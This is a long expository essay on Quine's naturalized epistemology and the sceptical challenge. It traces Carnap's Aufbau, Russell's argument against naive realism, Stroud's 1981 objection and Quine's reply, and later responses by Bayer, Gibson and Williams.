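Rudolf Carnap came nearest to carrying this out, in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), or "The Logical Structure of the World". According to Rocknak's *Understanding Quine in Terms of the Aufbau*, Carnap started with "elementary experiences" (which Quine took to be everything a person experiences at one moment) and a single relation between them, remembering one as similar to another. He meant to introduce everything else by rules for turning any statement about a new object into statements about objects he already had. Because an elementary experience has no parts, he could not pick out redness as an ingredient of one, so he used the similarities among experiences to construct substitutes for such ingredients.

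The construction broke down when Carnap moved from the visual field to physical space. He needed to translate sentences of the form "quality q is at place x, y, z at time t", such as one that puts a colour at a point on a wall. Verhaegh (2014) explains in *Quine's Argument from Despair* that Carnap gave only a list of conditions that the whole assignment of colours to places should satisfy as far as possible. He could not do better because some experiences are hallucinations or come from disturbances in the eye, and nobody can recognise these in isolation. A driver who sees a shining pool on the road ahead, for example, concludes that there was no pool only when she reaches the spot and finds it dry. Since later experience can always overturn an assignment, no definition can settle it in advance.

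Quine thought the difficulty was general. A single statement about bodies usually has no consequences for experience of its own, because people derive predictions from many statements together. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers could have blamed either Newton's law of gravitation or their list of planets. They looked for another planet and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they again looked for an unknown planet, but this time Newton's theory was at fault. In neither case could they tell from the failed prediction alone which statement was wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made this point about theories in physics, and Quine extended it to most of what we say about the world, a view philosophers call holism. If it is correct, one might state the observational evidence for a whole theory, but one cannot translate the theory sentence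 by sentence into statements about observations.

Carnap gave up strict translation in 1936 and allowed rules that explain a term only in part. One such rule for "soluble" would be that if you put a thing in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves open whether a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble. Quine thought that Carnap had lost the main benefit of the project, because partial rules, unlike full definitions, do not show that scientists could in principle do without words for bodies, and so that those words are harmless.

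### The argument of 1969

With this history in place, Quine's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers tried to base science on sense experience by deriving its truths from observations and by translating its terms into observational ones.
2. The derivation is impossible, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed.
3. The translation would still have been worth having, since it would have made the evidence for science explicit and shown that physical concepts are dispensable.
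4. The translation is impossible too, because single statements about bodies seldom have their own consequences for experience.
5. What we can still hope for is to understand how people get from observation to theory. Psychologists can study how they actually do it, which is better than inventing a way in which they might have done it.
6. So the theory of knowledge should continue as a chapter of psychology.

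Earlier philosophers would have rejected step 5 as circular, since psychology is one of the sciences whose basis was in question. Quine agreed that using science to validate science defeats the purpose. But he said that worrying about circularity has little point once we have stopped hoping to deduce science from observations. Someone who only wants to understand how observation and science are connected may use whatever information she has. Quine did not intend this understanding to be any better than the science it is about. Similarly, a linguist can write a grammar of English in English to describe how the language works, though it would be absurd to do so to prove that English makes sense.

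The psychologist in Quine's programme studies a person who receives patterns of light and other stimulation and eventually produces a description of the three-dimensional world and its history. Quine wanted to know how such "meager" input leads to such "torrential" output. The psychologist is in the same position as her subject, because she too arrived at her psychology, and the rest of her science, from this kind of stimulation. Quine used the term "reciprocal containment" because the theory of knowledge is part of science and also has to explain how people construct science.

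Quine also changed what counts as observation. Philosophers who hoped to justify science from its foundations had to begin with what a person is aware of, and they disagreed about whether that is a flat patch of colour or a solid cube. Quine instead defined an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. Such sentences are mostly about physical objects, not private sensations. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson had argued that a physicist sees an X-ray tube where a novice sees only glass and wires, so there is no neutral observation to test theories against. Quine replied that we can always consider a wider community of speakers until we find sentences on which everyone agrees. This answers Hanson but not the sceptic, since people who shared a systematic illusion would also agree with one another.

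### Certainty and weaker support

Step 2 shows only that observations do not *prove* scientific theories. Many philosophers had already accepted this and were looking for something weaker than proof. Verhaegh cites Harvey Siegel and Jaegwon Kim, who point out that a philosopher can give up certainty and still seek a basis for knowledge that does not depend on science. The basic beliefs would need only some initial credibility. If that project is still open, Quine moved to psychology too soon.

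Johnsen (2005), in *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"*, explains that Quine did not look for a weaker connection because he had long believed there was none. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine wrote that physical objects and gods are both myths, and that physical objects are better only because they help us more in dealing with our experience. Much later, in *Pursuit of Truth*, he said that observation by itself can refute a theory but can support one only in combination with other theoretical beliefs. Johnsen concludes that Quine gave up the search for logical links between bare observation and theory but did not give up the question of which theories people ought to accept. Quine repeatedly told Hilary Putnam that he had not meant to rule out such questions.

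If Johnsen is right, the argument of 1969 no longer has a gap, but Quine has conceded a good deal to the sceptic. Quine seems to accept that past observations do not favour the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow over its rivals, and that the belief needs independent support. The only premise he can still resist is that nobody has such support. He can reply that the rest of our theory of the world provides it. On his view, anyone who learns from observation relies on background beliefs, as the archaeologist did with the monolith. This reply is acceptable if the sceptic has not called those background beliefs into question.

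### Doubts that start from knowledge

In *The Nature of Natural Knowledge* (1975), Quine gave a different reason for using science against the sceptic. Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, and Verhaegh both quote the paper. Quine observed that people began to distrust their senses because of illusions, such as mirages and sticks that look bent in water. An illusion is something that seems to be a material object, or to have some property, when it isn't or doesn't, so nobody can recognise one without believing in real bodies to contrast it with. If a creature had sensations but no idea of a body, a stick in water would give it a bent visual sensation and then a straight tactile one. It would find no conflict between them, because it would not take both to belong to one stick. Quine counted the belief in bodies as rudimentary science, and he concluded that scepticism is "an offshoot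 of science" and that sceptical doubts are scientific doubts.

Quine described the modern version of the sceptic's doubt in his book *The Roots of Reference*. Scientists have found that we learn about distant objects only through light, sound and other impacts on our sensory surfaces. These impacts seem to give us very little evidence, so one may ask how we could know that our science was true, even if it was. Quine said that philosophers may use science to answer this challenge because the challenge comes from within science. He thought that earlier philosophers had not recognised the strength of their own position, and he called their fear of circularity "needless logical timidity".

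This is a good reply to someone whose only ground for doubt is that the senses sometimes deceive us. She knows that the stick in the water is really straight, and she relies on ways of telling when sight misleads, so she can hardly object if a physicist explains refraction to her. But the standard sceptical argument needs only the possibility of a dream in which experience is just as it is now. Quine might say that we got the idea of experience as separate from bodies by studying eyes and nerves, but a person can learn an idea from a theory and then use it to question the theory. Other sceptical arguments have no visible connection with the science of perception. Hume's doubt about induction requires only that we can imagine nature changing its course, and Agrippa's trilemma only that we keep asking for reasons. Quine's remark about scientific doubts is therefore true of some sceptical arguments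 and doubtful for others.

Quine did not apply his remark about timidity consistently. He thought that natural selection might explain why induction works as well as it does, since creatures that classified things unhelpfully would have left fewer descendants. But he admitted that this could not *justify* induction, because biologists rely on induction. The same objection seems to apply to someone who uses optics to justify trusting her eyes. Perhaps he meant that we may use science to explain our knowledge but not to justify it, which would fit his 1969 paper. However, the remark, as Stroud quotes it, expressly covers the project of "substantiating" our knowledge of the external world.

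### Russell's argument from physics

Russell had already offered an argument in which science undermines its own starting point. Stubenberg (2024), in *The Place of Naïve Realism in Russell's Changing Accounts of Perception*, traces his long quarrel with naive realism, the view that things are just as they seem. Russell recalled adopting it in 1898 and rejoicing in the thought that grass is really green. By 1910 he was a critic of the view. The argument he gave in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) is very short. Let N be naive realism and P be physics, in which Russell included physiology:

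1. If N, then P.
2. If P, then not N.
3. So if N, then not N.
4. Therefore not N.

This argument is a reductio, which assumes a claim in order to derive its falsity or an absurdity from it. The argument is valid. To support premise 2, Russell said that according to physics, seeing a stone comes at the end of a long causal chain that starts from the stone. Events at the two ends are unlikely to resemble each other except in certain very abstract ways. So the coldness of snow as physicists describe it is quite different from the coldness we feel, and an observer who thinks he is observing a stone is really observing its effects on himself.

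Premise 1 is much weaker. Russell wrote that naive realism "leads to" physics, and *What Does Russell's Argument against Naive Realism Prove?* accepts McLendon's 1956 criticism that this phrase can be about history or about logic. Physicists plausibly did begin by trusting their eyes, but if Russell meant only that, his argument is invalid, because people can reach a true theory by starting from a false belief. If he meant that naive realism logically implies physics, the argument would be valid but the premise would be false, since nothing about wavelengths follows from "grass is green, just as it looks".

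According to the same paper, physics presupposes naive realism, so the implication in premise 1 should be reversed to "if P, then N". Together with "if P, then not N", this implies that *physics* is false. A sceptic would welcome that result, but the new premise is doubtful. To read a dial, a physicist must see where the pointer is, but she need not believe that the dial in itself has the whiteness she experiences. The abstract resemblance that Russell allowed may be all she needs. The paper also mentions phenomenalism, the view that bodies are constructions out of experience, as a way to reconcile physics with naive realism. Carnap's difficulties show how hard it would be to work that view out in detail.

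Even if Russell's own argument succeeded, it would not establish scepticism. Physics implies that there is a stone at the other end of the causal chain, so if physics is true, it refutes only the belief that the stone is just as it looks. To reach scepticism, a sceptic must add that someone who observes only effects on herself cannot know what causes them. It would then follow that if physics is true, nobody knows that it is. Stroud sketches an argument of this general shape. Either science gives us knowledge of the world or it does not. If it does, we know from science that our senses supply too little information to tell us what the world is like, which means that we know nothing about the world after all. So in either case we know nothing about it.

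Quine conceded that sceptics may legitimately argue from science. He said that he was not accusing the sceptic of begging the question, and that the sceptic is "quite within his rights in assuming science in order to refute science". Sceptics do not refute themselves by starting from scientific knowledge, just as a mathematician does not contradict herself by supposing that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there is none.

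Quine can still deny that anyone has completed the reductio, because physicists have not discovered that people cannot learn about causes from their effects. Physicists do so all the time, for instance when they work out how hot a star is from its light. The sceptic may answer that they can do this only because they already know something about what makes things glow. That is true, but to make it a general argument she has to claim that such knowledge could never have begun from the effects alone. This is a philosophical claim about evidence, and she must defend it separately because physics does not establish it. Stroud objected that anyone who does accept the sceptical conclusion can no longer use science to escape it, and Quine answered him in 1981.

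### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Quine took his favourite picture of our situation from Otto Neurath, who, like Carnap, belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active between the wars. Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever putting it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they must stand on other planks as they work. Quine had adopted the image by November 1944, in notes that Verhaegh quotes at the front of his book *Working from Within*. In the same notes, Quine wrote that a philosopher would like to stand outside the world that imprisons the scientist, but that there is "no such cosmic exile".

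Russell thought his argument showed that science seems to be at war with itself. If science is like Neurath's ship, which its sailors must rebuild while afloat, the same events look like an ordinary repair. Physicists relied on their eyes while they developed optics and physiology, then used those sciences to correct the belief that colours are in things just as we see them. They still trusted their eyes for most purposes, including reading instruments. Even a very old and basic belief can be replaced this way, provided that people do not try to replace everything at once, as Descartes did.

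But Neurath's sailors know that their ship is afloat. The sceptic asks whether ours is, and she thinks everything would seem the same to us if it were not. Successful repairs cannot settle that question, and the image does not show that it is illegitimate, so Quine needs an argument that nobody can stand outside science to ask it.

### What changed Quine's mind

Verhaegh believes that Quine had such an argument and that readers who concentrate on the 1969 paper miss it. Most commentators think Quine became a naturalist because every attempt to find a foundation for science had failed. David Shatz called this "the argument from despair". It looks like a surrender to the sceptic, who had always said there was no foundation.

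The dates count against this reading. Quine wrote in 1948 that there was no likelihood of translating every sentence about physical objects into the language of sensations, and by 1951 he had explained why. Yet in 1948 he gave the language of sensations a special priority in the theory of knowledge, and in 1951 he still described our evidence as sense-data. He became an explicit naturalist only in the following decade, so the failure of translation cannot have been enough to convert him. Verhaegh finds the argument from despair in only two of Quine's papers, from 1969 and 1975. When Quine described Carnap's project again in 1995, he did not use its failure as a reason for naturalism.

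On Verhaegh's account, Quine changed his mind when he decided that sense-data are theoretical posits too. George Berkeley held that we see only a two-dimensional array and have to work out depth from it. Quine thought that philosophers who agreed with Berkeley had got this idea from knowing that the surface of the eye is two-dimensional, not from introspection, as they supposed. Ordinary people see solid things in space, and painters need training before they can reproduce a scene as a flat arrangement of colours. Our memories are mostly of things and events, not of sensations. If Quine was right, the sense-data that were supposed to be a foundation for science already depended on science.

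A philosopher might try to avoid this by using simpler reports, such as "red patch now". Verhaegh reconstructs Quine's answer from what Quine wrote about children learning to talk. An infant may learn to say "fluffy cat" as one unbroken sound when cats are present, much as she cries when hurt. She does not use "cat" to refer to anything, and she will not take the sentence back if she discovers that the animal was a toy. An adult uses the same words in many other sentences and can withdraw what she said. Because the infant's utterance is free of theory, nothing follows from it about the world. The adult's sentence can count for or against a theory because it shares words with the theory, but by then its meaning depends partly on that theory. On Quine's view, no sentence can be both independent of theory and logically connected to it, as a foundation for science would have to be.

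This argument is much stronger than the one from despair. It applies to Kim's and Siegel's modest philosopher, because it does not depend on anyone's wanting certainty. It also counts against the sceptic who says that she knows her own experiences but nothing about bodies, since she would have to describe those experiences in words that get their meaning from talk of bodies. However, it relies on a strong form of holism, according to which even the meaning of "red" depends on a whole theory. A foundationalist need not accept that, and she may add that experiences can justify beliefs even if nobody can describe them in neutral terms. Stroud's objection, which Strawson accepted, applies here too. Even if we must believe in bodies to describe our experience, that belief could be false.

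Verhaegh distinguishes between sceptics who claim to judge science from outside and sceptics who raise doubts from within it. Quine dismissed the outside challenge as incoherent, but he admitted that sceptical scenarios are live possibilities when raised from within. A sceptic who argues by reductio doesn't need an outside standpoint, because she tries to derive an absurdity from the scientist's own beliefs. Quine's stronger argument, the charge of incoherence, therefore doesn't answer her, and he has to show where her reasoning goes wrong.

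### What kind of answer this is

Quine's work relies on psychology, so it will not persuade a sceptic who accepts only her own experiences and the rules of reasoning. He has a better chance with someone who came to doubt her senses by reading about optical illusions or the physiology of the eye. She already accepts some science, and he can ask her why she trusts the findings that raise her doubts but not the rest.

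Quine's answer is incomplete as a refutation of the standard sceptical argument. He would have to reject either the premise that knowledge requires us to rule out the possibility that we are dreaming or the premise that we cannot rule it out, and Stroud notes that Quine never explains how we rule out the dream or the demon. He comes closest when he compares bodies with molecules. Physicists accept molecules because a theory that includes them is simple and accounts for what they observe, and Quine thought that belief in ordinary bodies is justified in the same way, although nobody remembers adopting it. Stubenberg reports that Russell also appealed to simplicity to defend belief in bodies, in *The Problems of Philosophy*, but gave up this defence in a manuscript of 1912. Russell saw no reason to expect the true laws of nature to be simple unless somebody had created the universe to delight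 mathematicians. Quine would need to answer that objection before he could use simplicity against the dream, and later naturalists tried to answer it by treating sceptical hypotheses as rival theories.

Quine can do more for Alston's perplexed person, who already relies on her senses but wants a reason to. She can learn from psychology how perception works, when it fails and how people discover the failures. That may be enough if she is worried about particular weaknesses of the senses. But if she wants a reason to trust the senses that does not come from using them, Quine has none to give and thinks she should stop looking for one.

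Quine's answer does best at Higginbotham's task of explaining how knowledge comes about, but even here there is a difficulty. A theory of how pigeons find their way home has to explain why they end up at home, not just why they fly in a certain direction. Quine's psychologist can explain why people who receive certain stimulation come to believe in bodies. To explain how they *know* about bodies, she must also explain why the belief is true, or at least why beliefs formed in this way usually are. She can do this by mentioning the chairs and trees that caused the stimulation, and a naturalist will see nothing wrong with that. But Quine also held that the same stimulation is compatible with other theories of the world. Someone troubled by that will ask why the psychologist's explanation should use her own theory, with its chairs and trees, rather than one of the others.

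## 1981 to 1991: Stroud's objection and the replies to it

Quine's psychologist explains how a man knows that there is a tree in front of him by describing the tree, the light it reflects and the belief that results. In a 1981 paper, Barry Stroud asked what happens when the psychologist applies this explanation to herself. Quine replied in the same volume, and Stroud restated the objection, with an answer to Quine, in the sixth chapter of *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* (1984). Stroud accepted the scientific study of perception, but he objected to Quine's idea that it could explain how *any* knowledge of the external world is possible while treating everything we believe about that world as a "construction or projection" from meagre stimulation.

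### Checking another person's beliefs

Stroud begins with a case in which Quine's method works. A psychologist watches a man who is looking at a tree. She knows what light is reaching his eyes and hears him say, "There is a tree." A good enough painting could have sent him the same pattern of light, so the light alone does not settle whether his statement is true. In that sense she can call his belief a "posit" or "projection", as Quine does. She can still credit him with knowledge, because she can see the tree too.

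The man can be right about the tree without knowing that it is there. Stroud imagines someone who is convinced that a jar contains exactly 1,417 beans, although he never counted them and nobody told him. The psychologist knows what convinced him, and she knows the number is correct because she filled the jar. She can explain why he believes it and why there are that many beans, but she has not explained how he got the number right, because he was merely lucky. To explain the first man's knowledge, she has to show that he believes there is a tree partly because it is there. For that she needs information about the tree, which she cannot get from his saying that there is one.

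Suppose that a barrier hides whatever is in front of him. The psychologist still knows what is happening at his eyes and what he says. She can report that he posits a tree, but she cannot tell whether he is right, so she cannot explain how he knows. In practice she would walk round the barrier to check.

### Applying the explanation to oneself

Quine wanted a general account, and he accepted that the psychologist's own science is a projection too. Stroud argues that she cannot believe this about all her beliefs and still explain how she knows anything:

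1. To explain how a person knows about the world, the psychologist needs independent information about the part of the world that his beliefs concern.
2. If she regards all her own beliefs about the world as projections, she must regard whatever she uses to check them as a further projection.
3. So she has no independent information with which to explain her own knowledge.
4. She cannot explain the man's knowledge either, because her beliefs about his tree are among her projections.

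Stroud accepts that people check their beliefs against the facts. If a woman thinks that a book is in the next room and goes to look, he would say that she has compared her belief with the way things are. But if she also holds that all her beliefs about the world are projections, she has to say instead that she received more stimulation and still has only beliefs, including a stronger or different one about the book.

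She is in a worse position than the psychologist behind the barrier, who at least knew what was happening at the man's eyes. Her beliefs that she has eyes and that light strikes them are also beliefs about the physical world, so they too belong to the projection. Stroud compares her to someone alone in the dark who hears the words "There is a tree" and has no other information. She may believe a long story about retinas and language learning, but she could not regard it as something she knows or has reason to believe.

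Her beliefs might still be true and connected with the facts in the right way, in which case they could be knowledge. Many externalists would be content with that, but Stroud was not. He claims in this chapter that nobody who accepted Quine's picture could understand how our beliefs amount to knowledge.

The weak point seems to be step 2. The man's belief in the tree was both a projection and knowledge, and it is unclear why the psychologist's belief can't be both too. Stroud would answer that calling the man's belief a projection was harmless because the psychologist had seen the tree herself, and nobody was then calling her belief a projection. On his view, once everyone's beliefs are described as projections, no observer is left to confirm that any of them are correct. Quine can reply that the psychologist confirms her belief by looking again, like anyone else. Whether looking again counts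 as confirmation depends on how Quine understands the stimulation she receives.

### Stimulation as a cause and as evidence

Quine hoped to avoid old disputes about what we are aware of in perception by talking only about physical events at the sense organs. But he also said that these events give us little information and that our theory goes far beyond it. Stroud argues that Quine cannot consistently do both.

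An impact on the retina causes events in the nerves and brain, and eventually a belief. Each event leads to the next, leaving no gap for the person to bridge by inference. It also makes no sense to call the first event "meagre" in comparison with the last. Information can be meagre in the required sense, as when a detective who knows only that there is a footprint in the flower bed cannot say who left it. So when Quine says that our sensory input fails to settle which theory is true, he must be treating the input as evidence, which a person could have without knowing anything about bodies. The sceptic needs the same division between what our senses give us and what is true of the world. If Quine treats the input only as a cause, he avoids this division, but he is then doing physiology and no longer asking how evidence relates to theory.

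Quine would have said that he got the division from science, which had itself shown how limited its evidence is. Stroud doubts that science has shown this. Scientists have found that there is no clairvoyance, and that people learn about distant things only when something stimulates their sense organs. This is a fact about what causes our beliefs, and we cannot infer from it how much evidence we have for them. In *Science Itself Teaches*, Keil (2003) traces Quine's habit of introducing claims with that phrase, and regrets that Quine took so little interest in what distinguishes the philosophical part of a scientific investigation. The question of how much evidence we have seems to belong to that part.

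Stroud, like Kant, thought that if we separate everything we get through the senses from everything that is true of the world, we can never explain how we know about the world. He took this as a reason to give up the separation, not as proof that we know nothing. Quine kept the separation because without it he would have had no general problem for his psychologist to solve.

### Two separate charges

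In *Quine's Acquiescence in Skepticism*, Bayer distinguishes two charges that critics can mean when they accuse Quine of failing to answer the sceptic. One is that he begs the question by using science, which the sceptic has put in doubt. The other is that his own theory leads to scepticism, even if he may use as much science as he likes. The argument about projections supports the second charge. According to this argument, even if the psychologist may use any science she wants, she cannot explain her knowledge while accepting Quine's description of it.

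Stroud supports the first charge with Quine's concession that the sceptic may assume science in order to refute it. Once someone has argued from physiology that nobody knows anything about the physical world, she can no longer cite physiology against that conclusion. Stroud illustrates the point with Neurath's ship. A saboteur who has been on board since the voyage began could saw round the small part that represents our sensory evidence and set the rest adrift, perhaps even with one foot on it as he saws.

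But it matters when the naturalist appeals to science. Bayer points out that she may do so while still examining the sceptic's argument, to show that its conclusion does not follow. Suppose someone assumes that a railway timetable is correct and deduces that two trains must collide every morning. We can fairly point to another page of the timetable, which shows that one of the trains waits in a siding. The naturalist likewise uses only what the sceptic has assumed, so she does not beg the question against a sceptic who argues from science, provided that she finds a mistake in the argument. She has no such defence against a sceptic who assumes no science and relies only on the possibility of a lifelong dream.

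### Quine's reply

In his "Reply to Stroud" (1981), which both Stroud and Bayer quote, Quine denied that there is anything special about putting ourselves in the subject's place, calling it "a routine matter of analogies and causal hypotheses". A doctor who has learned from her patients what high blood pressure does to the arteries can apply this to herself, and a psychologist can do the same with what she has learned about eyes. Quine added that we may have to use the word "know" less strictly than usual, since any scientific belief may turn out to be wrong.

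Stroud can accept the comparison with the doctor, since he agrees that what is true of people in general is also true of the psychologist. But the doctor does not regard all of medicine as a projection while she diagnoses herself. Weakening the word "know" doesn't help either, because Stroud never demanded certainty. He asked only for an explanation of how someone comes to be right without just being lucky, like the man with the beans.

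Quine also replied that "my only criticism of the skeptic is that he is overreacting". Scientists have discovered that our senses sometimes deceive us, and the sceptic responds by rejecting science altogether. Stroud agrees that some doubts are overreactions. He would be foolish, for example, never to trust his car again if it once failed to start in freezing weather on a high mountain. But the sceptical argument depends on the claim that everything we get through our senses fits countless hypotheses about the world, not on occasional illusions. Someone who cannot tell by looking whether a bird is a goldfinch, a goldcrest or a canary is not overreacting when she says she does not know it is a goldfinch.

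Quine also described what would justify the sceptic. If our scientific predictions began to fail tomorrow while predictions based on dreams began to succeed, we might reasonably doubt even the broadest outlines of our theory of nature, though this would still be a scientific doubt. Stroud thinks that Quine has mistaken scepticism for a rival theory that currently has poor evidence. The sceptic claims that no theory about what lies beyond our sensory evidence has better support than its rivals. If that is true, more observations will not change it, and the doubt was as well justified in the 1630s as it is today.

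Quine also replied to Stroud's worry that the world might be completely different from the way we take it to be. He understood this possibility in terms of what he called proxy functions. Someone could reinterpret every word in our language to refer to something else, for instance by letting "rabbit" refer to brief stages in a rabbit's life, and adjust the other words to match. People would still accept the same sentences in response to the same stimulation. Quine concluded that, in accepting our theory as a whole, we claim only that the world is "so structured as to assure the sequences of stimulation" that we expect. This leaves much less for us to be wrong about, and a demon who reliably supplied the right sequences would seem to make the theory true. But most people who say that there is a tree in the garden mean more than that something will keep their experiences in order. Bayer notes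 that many philosophers would regard Quine's view as conceding everything to the sceptic.

Quine can make this reply without begging the question if the sceptic argues only from illusions. But the reply does not answer the charge that his theory leads to scepticism, because he never gives up the claim that our evidence fits many theories. This claim makes the sceptic's conclusion look reasonable.

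### Whether one can doubt everything from within

Roger Gibson defended Quine in 1988 by arguing that Stroud had neglected half of Quine's "reciprocal containment", the claim that the theory of knowledge is itself part of science. On this view, a sceptic can use some scientific beliefs to cast doubt on others, but she must still take some for granted. To say that our sensory input is meagre, for example, she must believe in nerve endings. Gibson concluded that doubting all our knowledge at once is incoherent.

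Bayer's answer is convincing. Gibson says that the sceptic needs an "interim acceptance" of science, but anyone who argues by reductio accepts her premises only temporarily. Quine himself wrote in *Word and Object* (1960) that we are limited in where we start "even if not … where we may end up", and that we may kick away a ladder after climbing it. He may have been thinking of physicists who begin with ordinary objects and end with particles, but his remark applies equally to a sceptic who begins with nerve endings.

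*Gavagai Redox* (2006), an unsigned draft, defends Quine differently. It argues that sceptics take the existence of immediate sensations for granted and assume that whatever we can conceive is possible and relevant, though they present their hypotheses as neutral tests that any belief should pass. The draft compares the sceptic to a customer at a garage who, when the mechanic says he can fix her car, asks whether he could still fix it if cars, tools and his own abilities were quite different from what he supposes. He does not have to show that he could, since he is a good mechanic if he can fix cars as they are. Similarly, the draft argues, whether our beliefs are knowledge depends on how our minds and the world actually work, and for that we should consult our best theory.

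The comparison works against anyone who thinks that a belief is knowledge only if it would be true in every world we can imagine, but the sceptic need not think this. She asks why we suppose that we are in the world our theory describes, when our experience would be the same in other worlds. Similarly, if a customer cannot tell mechanics from impostors, it does not help her to learn that this man can fix her car if he is a mechanic.

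Quine's defenders can also appeal to his claim that nobody can step outside science to judge it. Bernecker (2003), in *Skeptizismus, naturalismus und quine*, finds that this naturalism is Quine's only argument against scepticism. Quine treats sceptical challenges as idle, without showing that they are incoherent, because they demand an objective understanding of human knowledge that we could gain only from an outside position we cannot take up. According to Bernecker, Quine's only reason for naturalism is his confidence in the natural sciences. Bernecker suspects that Quine did not argue for it because he expected the sceptic to reject any argument he gave.

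Bernecker seems too harsh about Quine's reasons, since Quine did have an argument against an outside standpoint. But that argument does not apply to a sceptic who works from within, so Bernecker's main complaint still holds.

### Living with the sceptic's conclusion

Bayer suggests that both sides have misread Quine. Quine's critics assume that he wanted to avoid scepticism, and his defenders assume that he had a way to refute it. On Bayer's reading, Quine accepted that our evidence gives no deductive or inductive support to belief in bodies over its rivals, but thought this did not matter because we have practical reasons to keep the belief. In another paper of 1981, Quine said that the sceptic overreacts "when he repudiates science across the board". If Bayer's reading is right, Quine thought the sceptic's mistake was to stop using science, not to deny that the evidence singles it out.

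This makes better sense of Quine's remark about tomorrow. If science is justified because it helps us predict our experience, it would lose that justification if it stopped doing so, and dreams would gain it if they started to predict our experience instead. It also explains how Quine could say that Hume's predicament is still ours without being troubled by it. He thought that we always speak from within some theory and can consider alternatives to it without regarding them all as true. Bayer calls this strategy "acquiescence", meaning that we take our own words and theories at face value although we know that we could have had others.

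Lars Bergström has explained why this will not satisfy a traditional epistemologist. If a person knows of two incompatible theories that have equal support, it is rational for her to suspend judgment between them. Finding one more convenient gives her no reason to believe it. Quine once proposed to call both theories true and remove the conflict by spelling a disputed word differently in each. For example, the universe would expand according to one theory, and the "youniverse" would not expand according to the other. He later moved away from this idea. If every such conflict were merely verbal, there would be less reason to worry about scepticism, but Quine would also lose one of his main reasons for giving up the traditional theory of knowledge.

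Richard Rorty raised a further difficulty. If there is no firm line between philosophy and science, he asked, why should science take over from philosophy, when the arts, politics or religion could do so instead and also help people to cope with their lives? Hilary Putnam agreed that it is arbitrary to value the prediction of nerve stimulation above coping in general. Quine's natural reply would be that he valued science as a source of truth and not of comfort. But he would then have to explain why successful predictions are a sign of truth, and the sceptic had asked for that very explanation.

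### Using science to block the argument

*Quine's Acquiescence in Skepticism* has a sequel, *Escape from the Humean Predicament*, which proposes to do what Quine did not do: to use science within the sceptic's argument in order to stop it. The main target is the claim that evidence never settles which theory is true. The sequel reconstructs the reasoning behind it as follows:

1. For every theory, there is a rival with the same observable consequences.
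2. Theories with the same observable consequences have equal support from observation.
3. So for every theory, there is a rival with equal support.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Quine based premise 2 on his view that scientists invent hypotheses, deduce what we should observe if the hypotheses are true, and then look. If observations can support a theory only in this way, two theories that predict the same things must have equal support. But observations may also support theories in other ways. Consider the hypotheses that a fossil shell once belonged to a living animal and that it formed inside the rock in just that shape. Both lead us to expect the same fossil, but what biologists know about living shellfish favours the first, and they did not learn it by deducing consequences from a hypothesis about the fossil.

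This is a promising way to resist the claim that every scientific theory has an equally good rival. It is less useful against the dream hypothesis, because a person could also dream everything that biologists observe about living shellfish. Blocking that hypothesis requires explaining why our experience supports a belief in shellfish at all. For this, the sequel draws on work on perception by the psychologist J. J. Gibson and the philosopher Jesse Prinz to defend a new kind of foundation for knowledge. It also admits that deeper doubts depend partly on philosophical assumptions, so Quine was wrong to call all sceptical doubts scientific. A naturalist who uses science to block the sceptic's argument will therefore have to do some philosophy as well.

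### Williams on knowledge of the world as a whole

Michael Williams thought the problem began earlier, when Stroud asked how any knowledge of the world is possible. In *Unnatural Doubts* (1991), he offered what he called a theoretical diagnosis of scepticism. He tried to show that the sceptic's argument is less natural than it looks, because it depends on a theory of knowledge that nobody has to accept. He did not try to show that the argument is incoherent.

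According to this theory, beliefs about our experience come first, and beliefs about bodies are justified only if we can derive them from beliefs about experience. Williams accepted that no truths about experience logically imply anything about bodies, and that we would know nothing of our surroundings without working sense organs, but he denied that either fact makes beliefs about experience come first. How much a person can learn by looking depends on the light, her eyesight and what she already knows, so there may be no single answer to what information the senses give us. Stroud made a similar point against Quine when he said that we cannot infer the extent of our evidence from the fact that we are not clairvoyant.

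Williams found a second assumption in the idea that "our knowledge of the external world" is a subject we could assess. Nishimura, in *Diagnostic Approach to Cartesian Skepticism*, illustrates the problem with everything that happened this Sunday. We can group these events together, but nobody expects a theory of them, because they have nothing interesting in common. Our beliefs about the world are just as mixed, ranging from particle physics to the chair in the corner. Williams thought that they could form a proper subject only if each had a fixed place in an order of justification, whatever the circumstances, and all of them rested on experience. He called the view that our beliefs are ordered this way epistemological realism.

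Williams preferred contextualism, the view that what a person is trying to find out determines which of her beliefs need support. A driver who wants to know how much petrol she has can read the gauge. If she wants to know whether the gauge works, she has to check it in some other way. In each case she starts with beliefs that are justified by default, and they stay justified unless she meets a specific reason for doubt. Williams agreed that someone who questions all her beliefs about the world together will find no way to justify them, but he denied that this shows she knows nothing when she reads her petrol gauge.

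If Williams is right, Quine's psychologist never has to treat all her beliefs as projections at the same time. She can rely on optics while she studies her eyes, and test the optics another time. Williams thus offers naturalists a way out, but Quine could not have taken it without changing his project, because it means giving up his ambition to explain all at once how we get from stimulation to our whole theory of the world.

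### Stroud's answer to Williams

On Stroud's account, the sceptic starts from curiosity about how people come to know anything at all about an independent world, not from the priority of experience. Because she wants to understand all such knowledge, she cannot explain one piece of it by relying on another. She then notices that she could be deceived about every physical object and still know what her experiences were like. Stroud therefore called the priority of experience a by-product of her inquiry.

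In a 1996 paper, Stroud added that he did not need epistemological realism and did not find it plausible. He argued that propositions have no degree of justification in themselves, because *people* are justified or unjustified in believing them. In his view, the general question needs only the truism that people gain their knowledge of the world on particular occasions, through their senses. He also argued that contextualism gives a general account of how people know things, on which they rely on default beliefs until a specific doubt arises. If Williams can offer such an account, he can hardly complain that there is nothing general to explain. To avoid this objection, Williams would have to say that claims to know something have nothing in common across contexts, which would require a new theory of meaning.

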